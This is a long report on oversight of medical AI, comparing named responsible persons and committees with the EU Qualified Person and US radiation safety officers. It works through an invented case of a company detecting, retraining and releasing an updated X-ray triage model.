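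The commission may be open to legal challenge. The law firm Machado Meyer's *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications* calls the council's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI "questionable". The council clearly regulates doctors and can require them to record their use of AI in a patient's notes, but its authority over how a hospital organises its software development is less certain. If a court agreed with the firm, the commission would be more at risk than the duties on individual doctors. The technical director's role might also be safer than the commission, since the director is a doctor under the council's discipline.

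The resolution had been in effect for only about three months at the start of December 2026, too short a time to judge how it works. The most useful early figure would be the number of institutions that have decided they have no systems of their own and so need no commission.

### Gottlieb's separate regime for academic centres

In the United States, the main open question about AI models that hospitals build themselves is whether they should count as medical devices. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticised the agency's approach in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, he proposed that Congress create a specific regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use.

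RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb opposes both existing options, which are to regulate such models as commercial medical devices or to leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported his plan. The plan is one author's proposal and would need an act of Congress.

There is a fair case for letting an academic centre retrain its own AI model without a new FDA application each time. A centre that builds an X-ray program for its own radiologists can watch every result, talk to the users the same day and retrain the model when a scanner changes, whereas a commercial manufacturer sells one version to hundreds of hospitals it may never visit. If each retrained version needed an application, the centre might keep an outdated model in use or give up building its own.

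In a commentary described by Penn LDI, researchers want local oversight of AI to be modelled on CLIA, the US federal rules for clinical laboratories. Those rules combine local expertise, checks and monitoring of each test's performance, and external review. They also require every laboratory to have a qualified director. Similar rules for AI would give a hospital a named responsible person and an outside inspection, neither of which a voluntary committee guarantees.

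University of California Health, which has six academic health centres, suggested regulatory sandboxes as another route in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). A sandbox lets an organisation try out a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. It would suit a new model better than one that has been in routine use for five years.

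The main objection is that a missed tumour is equally dangerous to a patient whoever wrote the software. In its response to the White House, UC San Diego recommended a unified approach to overseeing health AI tools, whether records vendors, AI companies or researchers developed them. That position conflicts with Gottlieb's proposal, although UC San Diego was not responding to him. Companies could also fairly complain if a university hospital's program faced a lighter standard than their own competing product.

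Committees may also lack independence, because the professor who built a model may bring in research grants and sit on the committee that reviews it. A separate regime would need to keep developers from voting on their own models and give an outsider access to the results, as CLIA's external review does for laboratories.

The boundary between in-house and commercial use would also be hard to maintain. Academic centres often run smaller hospitals in surrounding towns. If a centre installs its X-ray program in one of them, the program is still in-house on paper, but it is used with different scanners and patients, and its developers are an hour's drive away. A workable law could let the centre use the lighter regime only at sites where it has tested the program, and treat any transfer outside the organisation as a commercial release.

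## Older models: the Qualified Person for medicines and the radiation safety committee

The committees and named persons that now oversee medical AI rarely have an explicit legal power to stop it. Two older schemes give a named person this kind of power. In the European Union, a Qualified Person (QP) must certify every batch of a medicine before the company releases it. In American hospitals that treat patients with radioactive material, a radiation safety officer can stop unsafe work, and at larger programmes a committee with a fixed core of members oversees every use of the material.

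### A certificate for every batch

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a company to have at least one QP before it can get the manufacturing authorisation it needs to make or import medicines. The company must have the QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. EU device law uses the same words for a small manufacturer's external PRRC.

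The qualifications for a QP are much narrower than those for a PRRC, so a lawyer can become a PRRC but not a QP. A QP must have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve subjects, including analytical chemistry, microbiology and toxicology. The QP also needs two years' practical experience of analysing medicines and checking their quality at authorised manufacturers, or less after a longer degree.

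The QP must ensure that the company manufactured and checked each batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. Colleagues can run the tests, but the QP must certify in a register that the batch complies. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) gives detailed guidance on certification.

Suppose an antibiotic tablet should contain 500 milligrams, the authorisation allows 475 to 525, and a batch averages 468. The QP can't certify the batch, so the company can't lawfully release it, even if the sales director objects. Device law doesn't give the PRRC an equivalent power to block a release.

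Member states must enforce the QP's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may also suspend a QP as soon as proceedings for neglect of duty begin, before anyone has proved a fault. This gives QPs a strong personal reason to be careful. EU device law has no equivalent for the PRRC.

Despite these powers, the QP is not fully independent of the company. Articles 48 to 52 don't protect a QP from dismissal, and the holder of the authorisation may act as QP if personally qualified. The QP has some indirect protection, because a company that replaces its QP unexpectedly must immediately inform the regulator, which also inspects its factory. This would apply if the company fired its QP for rejecting the antibiotic.

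### The directive that replaces it

The EU published a new directive, 2026/2649, in its Official Journal on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a statement from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. Until then, the 2001 rules largely continue to apply.

The compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated in February 2026 keeps the certificate and the register. It adds that the QP must live and work in the EU and have practical experience suited to the types of product to be certified. Suspension of a QP would apply to every manufacturing authorisation concerned, so a consultant who neglected one client could lose several clients at once. A similar experience requirement would improve the rules for the PRRC, whose experience may have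 nothing to do with software.

The qualification conditions move to an annex, but this brings no "real relief", according to the trade news article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*. Companies that hoped for a larger pool of candidates will be disappointed.

### Draft Annex 22 and the AI on the production line

Medicines factories have started to use AI, for example in cameras that inspect vials and reject cracked ones. In July 2025 European regulators published a draft annex on AI for their guide to good manufacturing practice. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the version from an international network of medicines inspectorates, covers models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It does not cover AI-enabled medical devices, but it shows how regulators accustomed to a strict release system approach machine learning.

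For critical uses, the draft allows a factory to use only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. This excludes large language models and models that keep learning. For less critical tasks, a factory may use a language model if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable.

The draft requires experts in the manufacturing process, quality staff, data scientists and IT staff to cooperate closely, from the choice of algorithm to daily operation. All need adequate qualifications and defined responsibilities. This resembles IMDRF's principle of multidisciplinary expertise, but PIC/S goes further by making an expert in the process responsible for describing what the model is for and setting the results it must achieve. Both need approval before testing starts.

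The model's results must be at least as good as those of the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 95 of every 100 cracked vials, the camera must find at least 95, so the factory has to measure its inspectors' detection rate first. A hospital that applied this rule to the X-ray program would have to measure how long urgent films wait without it.

PIC/S also wants people who have seen the test data to stay out of training the model. If a company is too small for that, such a person may work on training only when paired with a colleague who hasn't seen the data. This exception is practical for a firm with nine employees, which could hardly run two separate teams.

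The rules on human review are the most useful part for medical AI. A factory may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then write down what the operator is responsible for, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records. In critical processes the operator may have to check every output. This draft requires the factory to keep checking that its operators perform well, whereas the EU's AI Act requires hospitals to assign competent overseers. The draft's rule seems better, given how often readers in the automation bias experiments accepted wrong output.

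After launch, the factory must monitor the model's performance and watch for drift in its inputs. Even a dimming lamp above the conveyor belt could matter. When an object that the camera examines changes, such as when a new vial is introduced, the factory needs to decide whether to retest the model. Hospitals seldom have to justify in writing why they did not retest a model after replacing a scanner.

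The draft annex never mentions the QP, who still has to certify the batch that the camera inspected. The twelve subjects a QP must study don't include statistics or computing, so even a QP with an excellent chemistry degree may be unable to judge whether 300 test vials were enough. The annex could fix this fairly simply by requiring the process expert to report test results and drift alarms to the QP.

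Annex 22 isn't final. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* has closed. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on technologies such as language models and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the ban, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* (2026), and held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first topic in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how to regulate adaptive and probabilistic models. Publication is planned for early 2027, according to minutes from EMA (2026).

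### How the radiation officer and committee divide the work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the medical use of radioactive material. Its binding regulation 10 CFR 35.24, *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, divides responsibility for radiation protection among management, an officer and sometimes a committee. The regulation's wording dates from 2018.

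Management appoints the radiation safety officer, who agrees in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection programme. Management must also give written approval for licence applications, some changes to the programme, and each doctor, pharmacist or physicist before that person starts work in an authorised role.

The radiation safety officer handles daily safety. The hospital must set out the officer's authority in writing and provide enough "organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" for the officer to identify problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations, and verify that the corrections were made. Without that verification, a manager could promise a repair, restart the work, and then forget the repair.

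A hospital needs a radiation safety committee only if its licence covers at least two of the higher-risk types of use, such as radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer and implanted radioactive seeds, or at least two types of treatment unit that contain a radioactive source. A department that does only diagnostic scans with tracers needs a radiation safety officer but no committee.

The committee oversees all uses of radioactive material under the licence. Its members must include the radiation safety officer, an authorised user for each type of use, someone from the nursing service and a manager who is neither the officer nor an authorised user. The hospital may add others. By contrast, the Joint Commission's guidance on AI does not guarantee a seat to nurses or front-line users.

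Suppose a routine check shows that a machine leaves its radioactive source in place too long, so patients receive 8 per cent more radiation than planned. The officer can stop treatments that morning without calling a meeting. The committee can then ask why earlier checks missed the fault and whether other machines have it. Nurses may know that staff had been skipping a step to save time, and the management representative can ask the people who control the budget to pay for a new timer. In its guidance on managing these programmes, the NRC expects executives to choose a representative who takes an active part in the committee.

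The rule also covers absence and delegation, which most AI rules don't cover. A qualified substitute may act as radiation safety officer for up to 60 days a year, and the hospital must notify the NRC. The officer may delegate tasks to associate officers, but not authority or responsibility. The NRC's *§ 35.2024 Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires the hospital to keep management's signed approvals for five years, and the officer's signed agreement and written authority for as long as it holds the licence. These records let an investigator quickly establish who was in charge and what that person was allowed to do.

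The rule doesn't specify how often the committee meets, how it votes or what happens if it disagrees with the officer. An officer with written power to stop work may still not use it against a senior surgeon. Decades of use don't prove that either scheme prevents harm, because factories and hospitals also face inspections, licence conditions and lawsuits, whose effects are hard to separate from those of having a named person.

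### What a batch has that a model lacks

Both schemes depend on measurements that are hard to make for machine learning.

| | Medicine batch | Radiation dose | X-ray program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Limits in the marketing authorisation | The dose the doctor prescribed | No single figure suits every hospital |
| How staff check it | Laboratory tests on samples | An instrument | Comparison with confirmed diagnoses |
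| When an error can show | Before release | Usually the same day | Often months later |
| How long a good result holds | Until the expiry date, if storage is correct | Until the source or machine changes | Until patients, scanners or medical definitions change |

The X-ray program may work well in a university hospital and badly in a rural clinic with an older scanner, whereas a tablet contains the same amount of antibiotic everywhere. A QP-style certificate for a new version would therefore have to state which scanners and patient groups the company tested, and give a date after which someone must check again. Without those limits, the certificate would imply more than the evidence supports.

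An officer with full authority to stop a program may also have to wait months for a good reason to use it. An instrument can reveal excess radiation in minutes, but a fall in a program's detection rate can take much longer to confirm. Suppose a hospital sees 20 chest films a month that show disease, and the program's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent. The hospital would need about 80 such films, or four months' worth, to distinguish the two rates reasonably well. If it set an alarm at 13 misses in those 80 films, it would catch the fall about five times in six, and would get a false alarm about one time in twenty if the rate had not changed.

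The QP's duty also begins with a release, but an AI system's performance can drift without one. If the maker of the X-ray program issues a version in January and a hospital changes its scanner in June, performance may drift with no new version for a QP to certify. The radiation officer's duty covers use, so that role is a closer match for drift. A manufacturer could reasonably copy the QP's veto over new versions, and a hospital could copy the officer's power to stop a system already in use.

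The new medicines directive also allows a company to carry out some manufacturing steps at decentralised sites under the QP of a central site. In the Council of the European Union's compromise text, that QP must audit the sites regularly, visit them, and immediately report any change that may affect quality or safety. The central site must have enough resources for the number of decentralised sites and their activity.

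That last condition would take a lot of work to meet for AI. If 40 hospitals use the X-ray program and the company releases a version every month, there are 480 combinations of version and hospital to check in a year. At half a day each, the checks take 240 days, more than one full-time employee can do. Hiring more people, releasing fewer versions or automating the routine checks would each be better than asking one person to sign 480 times without checking.

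Stopping also has different consequences. If someone switches off the X-ray program's flags, radiologists go back to reading films in order of arrival, so an unnecessary stop does little harm. If the software signs off normal films without a radiologist, switching it off may leave hundreds of films a day with nobody to read them. An officer could then have good medical reasons to hesitate. A written power to stop the software is of little use unless the hospital has spare reading time or an agreement with another department.

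A hospital that ignores its radiation safety officer risks losing its licence to use radioactive material. American hospitals need no comparable licence to use AI, so an AI officer whom a hospital appointed voluntarily would depend on its managers for support.

### From chief AI officer to AI safety officer

Hospitals have been creating a senior post for AI, usually as a management role rather than one based in safety law. Healthcare IT News' *The newest member of the health system C-suite?* describes a chief AI officer who sets strategy, oversees data privacy, reduces bias and makes sure staff use AI responsibly. In the article, Dennis Chornenky, chief AI adviser at UC Davis Health, says the main job is to speed up AI adoption while balancing safety and innovation.

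Someone whose success depends on how many AI tools the hospital adopts is poorly placed to hold a safety role, because they will find it harder to switch a tool off, especially one they recommended. A radiation safety officer isn't expected to increase the hospital's use of radioactive materials. A hospital could keep the chief AI officer and give the authority to switch tools off to somebody else, such as the head of patient safety. The researchers' proposal to model AI oversight on the rules for clinical laboratories, which require a qualified director, is closer to the older schemes.

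The main argument for a dedicated post is that the person needs enough time for the work. *Health system leaders split on this new C-suite role* quotes Ellen Wiegand, chief information officer of VCU Health, a Virginia health system that was looking for a chief data and AI officer at the time. She says that AI strategy cannot be an "other duty as assigned" on top of other leaders' jobs. Many clinical safety officers in England fit the work around another job, which supports the argument.

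Brett Oliver, a doctor interviewed in AMA's *Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?*, objects that a single AI officer lets everyone else relax and think, "Oh great, that's Brett, he's taking care of it". He imagines a vendor telling the staff who run a radiotherapy machine that it will get an AI upgrade in two weeks and they don't have to do anything. If those staff know nothing about AI, they may not realise they should ask questions or tell anyone. Oliver wants hospitals to raise everyone's basic knowledge of AI first.

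The objection is a good one, but it applies more to an officer working alone than to having an officer at all. The radiation rule addresses it by putting users and nurses on the committee and requiring managers to approve certain changes in writing. For AI, a hospital could block vendor upgrades until the officer approved them, so the staff in Oliver's example would not need to spot the danger themselves. They would still need enough training to notice when the upgraded machine behaved strangely.

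Cost is the other obstacle, particularly for small hospitals. The radiation rule offers a sensible compromise: every licensed hospital has an officer, but only those with several higher-risk uses need a committee. A rural hospital with one AI tool could similarly appoint a part-time officer, perhaps shared with its neighbours, and set up a committee when it bought a second tool that influenced diagnosis or treatment. A shared officer would need the authority to switch off the program at each hospital by telephone, since a fault may appear while the officer is at another site.

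## A worked example: one model update from alarm to release

Larkfield Imaging, an invented company with invented figures, shows how a manufacturer could divide the work of deciding when to stop a program and when a corrected version is good enough. The FDA authorised Larkfield's version of the X-ray program with a sensitivity of 92 per cent, which means it flags 92 of every 100 films that show the disease. Forty American hospitals use it to choose which films radiologists read first. A typical hospital takes 2,000 chest films a month, and one patient in ten has the disease.

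Larkfield chose to set up both an AI committee and a named responsible person. The committee consists of a radiologist, a data scientist who doesn't build the models, an imaging engineer, the head of radiology at a customer hospital and a patient representative. The responsible person has duties much like those of a European PRRC, and can also veto releases under the company's quality system.

### An alarm at 86 per cent

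Ten hospitals send Larkfield their final diagnoses. In July its monitoring team has 2,000 films with confirmed diagnoses, including 200 that show the disease. The program flagged 172 of the 200, or 86 per cent.

It missed 28 cases, compared with about 16 expected at 92 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 80.5 to 90.1 per cent. Larkfield must now investigate, because it decided in advance to do so whenever the whole interval falls below the authorised figure.

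The gap could still be due to chance. A program that really flags 92 per cent would miss 28 or more in only about one sample in 360, but a company that checks 20 patient groups every month runs 240 such tests a year. The 92 per cent is also an estimate. If it came from a study with 300 diseased films, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in 50.

A different mix of patients could also explain the fall. Suppose the program flags 94 per cent of cases in patients who can stand and 74 per cent in bedridden patients. If bedridden patients made up a tenth of the cases in the original study, the overall figure would be 92 per cent. If they make up four-tenths now, the overall figure would be 86 per cent, even though the program had not got worse for either group. Larkfield still couldn't close the matter, because 21 of the 28 missed cases would be in bedridden patients.

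The true figure may be lower than 86 per cent, because a case that both the program and the radiologist missed is counted only if someone diagnoses it later. The FDA made a related point in April 2026, when it refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that people may not learn a patient's true condition until the software has already contributed to a misdiagnosis.

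### Separate tasks and separate records

At Larkfield, the committee judges whether a change is good for patients, and the responsible person judges whether the company is allowed to make it. The responsible person also acts when there is no time for a meeting. Both must approve a release.

| Step | Responsible person: task and record | Committee: task and record |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Opens a case the same day; dated log entry | Receives the figures; note of receipt |
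| Interim warning | Decides and sends it; copy and list of recipients | Reviews it afterwards; minutes |
| Incident report | Decides whether the law requires one; the report, or reasons for not sending it | Radiologist advises on harm; signed opinion |
| Cause analysis | Sets the deadline; log entry | Accepts or rejects the explanation; minutes |
| Retraining | Checks that the change fits the authorised plan; signed checklist | Chooses which patient groups to test; list dated before training starts |
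| Independent test | Confirms that developers never saw the test films; access log | Questions the results; written answers |
| Decision | Signs or refuses; written reasons | Votes; each member's vote and any dissent |
| Release | Authorises each stage; list of versions by hospital | Sets the result that would halt it; dated limit |
| Renewed monitoring | Checks that hospitals are sending data; monthly entry | Reviews performance; minutes |

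Data scientists, engineers and regulatory staff do most of the work behind these entries. Keeping two sets of records helps an investigator, who would learn little from a single entry in the minutes that "the meeting agreed".

### The first days

On the day of the alarm, before anyone knows the cause, the responsible person warns all 40 hospitals that the program may be missing more disease than its label states. The warning includes a request to read unflagged films at least as soon as they would be read without the program. If the alarm is false, the hospitals lose some reading time, but if it is real, waiting a month to warn them would mean about 12 more unflagged cases at an average hospital.

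The incident report can't wait until the cause is known either. US law ordinarily gives a manufacturer 30 days from when it becomes aware of an event to report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Larkfield's radiologist therefore immediately reviews the 28 missed cases for patients whose treatment started late. The warning may also count as a correction that the company has to report separately.

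### Finding the cause and retraining

The share of bedridden patients is the same as in the original study. But 60 of the 200 cases come from X-ray machines whose maker updated their image-processing software in March. The program flagged 43 of those 60 (72 per cent) and 129 of the other 140 (92 per cent).

This is a strong lead, but comparing enough groups will turn up one that looks bad by chance. Larkfield tests it by processing the same raw images with the old and the new software. The program's scores fall with the new software, which confirms the cause. The responsible person narrows the warning to hospitals with the updated machines and asks whether they can switch back to the old processing. They can't, so Larkfield retrains the model.

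The developers use films from updated machines at hospitals that won't supply any of the test films. The test also needs 2,000 new films. Larkfield shouldn't reuse the sample that set off the alarm, because the old version may have done badly on it partly by chance, and almost any new version would then look like an improvement.

### What a predetermined change control plan allows

A significant change to a device ordinarily needs a new application to the FDA. Changes that the agency has reviewed in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), are exempt. Congress wrote such plans into device law in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan needs no further submission if the device remains safe and effective.

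FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the company expects to make them, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, and sets the results that a new version must achieve.
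- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The FDA reissued the guidance as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which also consists of recommendations. An authorised plan has more force. In the 2024 text, the FDA warns that a company that departs from its plan generally makes its device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and so illegal to sell. Most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission.

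Larkfield's plan allows it to retrain the model for new versions of the machines it already supports, and to reset the threshold. The 95 per cent interval for the updated model's sensitivity must lie wholly above 85 per cent, and the interval for the false-alarm rate, originally 10 per cent, must lie wholly below 14 per cent. The FDA asks applicants how they will keep a gain in sensitivity from causing too many false alarms, and the second limit is Larkfield's answer.

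| Change to the X-ray program | Inside Larkfield's plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining for the updated machines, with both limits met | Yes |
| The same retraining, with too many false alarms | No; the company records the failure and doesn't release the version |
| The same retraining, tested against radiologists' opinions when the plan specifies CT scans | No, because the test method differs |
| A new version only for hospitals with the updated machines | No, because the plan covers only updates for all hospitals |
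| Flagging collapsed lungs as well | No, because this is a new function |
| Signing off normal films without a radiologist | No, because this is a new use |

British regulators may draw a similar line. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* says that a company's ordinary change control can handle some updates, but that greater autonomy or broader diagnostic claims may require a new assessment. The document covers only products built on language models and isn't official policy.

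Few companies have a plan like Larkfield's. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had one. The researchers consider this a missed opportunity but couldn't identify what holds companies back. One possible reason is that a company has to predict its changes in enough detail for the FDA to judge them. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finalising guidance on plans for medical devices in general among the FDA's priorities for 2026.

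### Fourteen missed cases against ninety false alarms

Both versions now read the 2,000 new films. To keep the arithmetic simple, the old version again flags 172 of the 200 cases. The new version flags 186, or 93 per cent, but false alarms among the 1,800 healthy patients rise from 180 to 270. Larkfield would miss 14 fewer cases per 2,000 films but raise 90 more false alarms, or between six and seven for each extra case found.

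The radiologist should ask which cases the new version misses that the old one caught. A net gain of 14 could mean 20 cases gained and six lost. If all six are small tumours behind the heart, retraining has probably created a new weakness.

The data scientist needs to know whether the model has improved or merely flags more films, since lowering any model's threshold raises its sensitivity. The new version flags 177 cases when its threshold is set to produce 180 false alarms, the same number as before. So only five of the 14 extra cases come from better recognition of disease, and the other nine come from flagging more films.

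The imaging engineer would naturally ask for the results by machine. On the updated machines, the new version finds 13 more cases but raises 27 more false alarms. On all the others, it finds one more case and raises 63 more false alarms, so most hospitals would get extra work and almost no benefit.

The head of radiology should ask how many flagged films the department can read early. At 100 films a day, the old version flags about 18 and the new one about 23. If the department has time to read 20 early, with the old version it can read every flagged film early, including the 8.6 a day that show disease. The new version flags 9.3 films a day that show disease, but the department can't read all the flagged films early, and it gets to only about 8.2 of those 9.3 in time. At this hospital, the more sensitive version would help fewer sick patients unless radiologists read the films with the highest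 scores first.

The patient representative should ask what a false alarm does to a healthy person. Usually a radiologist reads the film sooner and finds nothing. But false marks made radiologists more suspicious in the aneurysm experiment, and if one false alarm in ten led to a CT scan, the new version would cause nine more scans per 2,000 films. The trade-off is also much worse in a screening programme where one person in fifty has the disease, because the new version would find about three more cases per 2,000 films and raise 98 more false alarms.

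### When the committee approves and the responsible person refuses

The committee votes four to one for release, with the head of radiology against. The majority argues, defensibly, that missing a tumour is far worse than reading a film early unnecessarily. The responsible person refuses to release the update because the false-alarm rate is 15 per cent, with an interval from about 13.4 to 16.7 per cent, and the plan requires the whole interval to be below 14 per cent.

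The refusal stands, and the chief executive can't sign instead. But refusing can also harm patients, because an average hospital will keep missing 14 more cases a month than it would with the new version. Larkfield's procedure therefore requires the responsible person to keep the warning in force, give written reasons within five days and state what would change the decision.

The company could apply to the FDA for permission to release this version, either everywhere or only for the updated machines. That may be best for patients in the long run, but it would probably take months. Raising the new version's threshold would be quicker. The developers must choose the new threshold using separate films and then test it on another 2,000 that nobody has used, because testing it on the same films used to choose it would overstate how well it works on others.

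A company that tests enough versions will eventually pass one by luck. Under the guidance, a company may repeat a failed test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Larkfield anticipated this problem, so its plan allows two candidates per retraining, each with its own test films. A company whose plan didn't mention a second candidate would be wise to ask the FDA before testing one.

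The second candidate flags 182 of 200 cases (91 per cent, with an interval of about 86.2 to 94.2 per cent) and raises 216 false alarms, a rate of 12 per cent with an upper bound of about 13.6 per cent. It meets both limits. At the typical hospital it flags just under 20 films a day, so the department in the example can read them all early. The committee approves it unanimously and the responsible person signs.

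The disagreement would have been harder to resolve if the first candidate had met both limits and the responsible person had refused because of the six lost cases. Under Larkfield's rule, the refusal would still hold, but the committee could ask an outside radiologist and an outside statistician for a written opinion within two weeks. The responsible person would have to answer it in writing. One stubborn person can therefore delay a good update, but that seems acceptable for the sake of a veto that the sales department can't remove. Larkfield also doesn't release a version that the responsible person would sign if the committee votes against it.

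### Release and renewed monitoring

Larkfield installs the new version at five hospitals for two weeks before sending it to the rest. IMDRF suggests phased releases because they can expose problems that testing missed. Two weeks is too short to measure sensitivity, since many diagnoses arrive months later, but it is long enough to count flags. The five hospitals take about 5,000 films in that time and should see about 1,000 flags. If they see 1,600, something has probably gone wrong with the installation.

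The engineers keep the old version ready in case they have to go back to it. That version misses more than a quarter of cases on the updated machines, so if they went back to it, the responsible person would have to reissue the warning at the same time.

Larkfield also writes to every hospital with the new figures. This is less common than it should be. Eglovitch reports that among the plans with arrangements for notifying users, 70 per cent used changes to the label or instructions and only 30 per cent used direct correspondence. A radiologist who never rereads the instructions might notice the extra flags and conclude that the program had got worse.

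Monitoring then starts again, and Larkfield compares the results with both the original 92 per cent and the new version's 91. Otherwise each update could be one point worse than the last without setting off an alarm. The FDA also expects a company to test a modified device against both the original and the latest version. Monitoring should be closest in the first year. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 authorised AI devices, 60 of which had recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study covered new devices, but an update can also introduce faults.

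### How the process fails

The process depends on hospitals sending data. If none of Larkfield's ten reporting hospitals had owned an updated machine, the program would have scored about 92 per cent and nobody would have investigated. RSNA, a radiologists' society, has pointed out that vendors have uneven access to real-world patient data. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested that clinicians could act as "smoke detectors" when a product strays from its intended purpose. That might work for a chatbot that gives strange advice, but probably not for a missing flag on an X-ray. Larkfield could offer a lower price to hospitals that return diagnoses, and make sure that those hospitals have every type of machine between them.

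Commercial pressure can affect every step. The sales director may want to delay the warning until a large customer has renewed its contract, or ask the developers to call the retraining a minor fix. After the first candidate fails, somebody will probably suggest that the 14 per cent limit was always too strict. The authorised plan helps the responsible person here, because Larkfield can't loosen the limit without going back to the FDA. Experienced companies can also have problems with testing. In its April 2026 decision, the FDA said that over several years it had put on hold every application in one category of radiology software, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results, although many of the companies had won authorisation before (Carey gives the details).

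A committee that meets every three months could leave the July alarm until October, by which time an average hospital would have about 36 more unflagged cases. Larkfield avoids some of this delay because the warning needs only one signature and any three committee members can hold an urgent meeting by telephone. Neither arrangement would help with a program that retrains and updates itself, which the FDA is willing to consider under a PCCP. The committee could not meet before each release, so it would have to set limits in advance, and the responsible person would need an automatic way to halt updates when the program crossed them.
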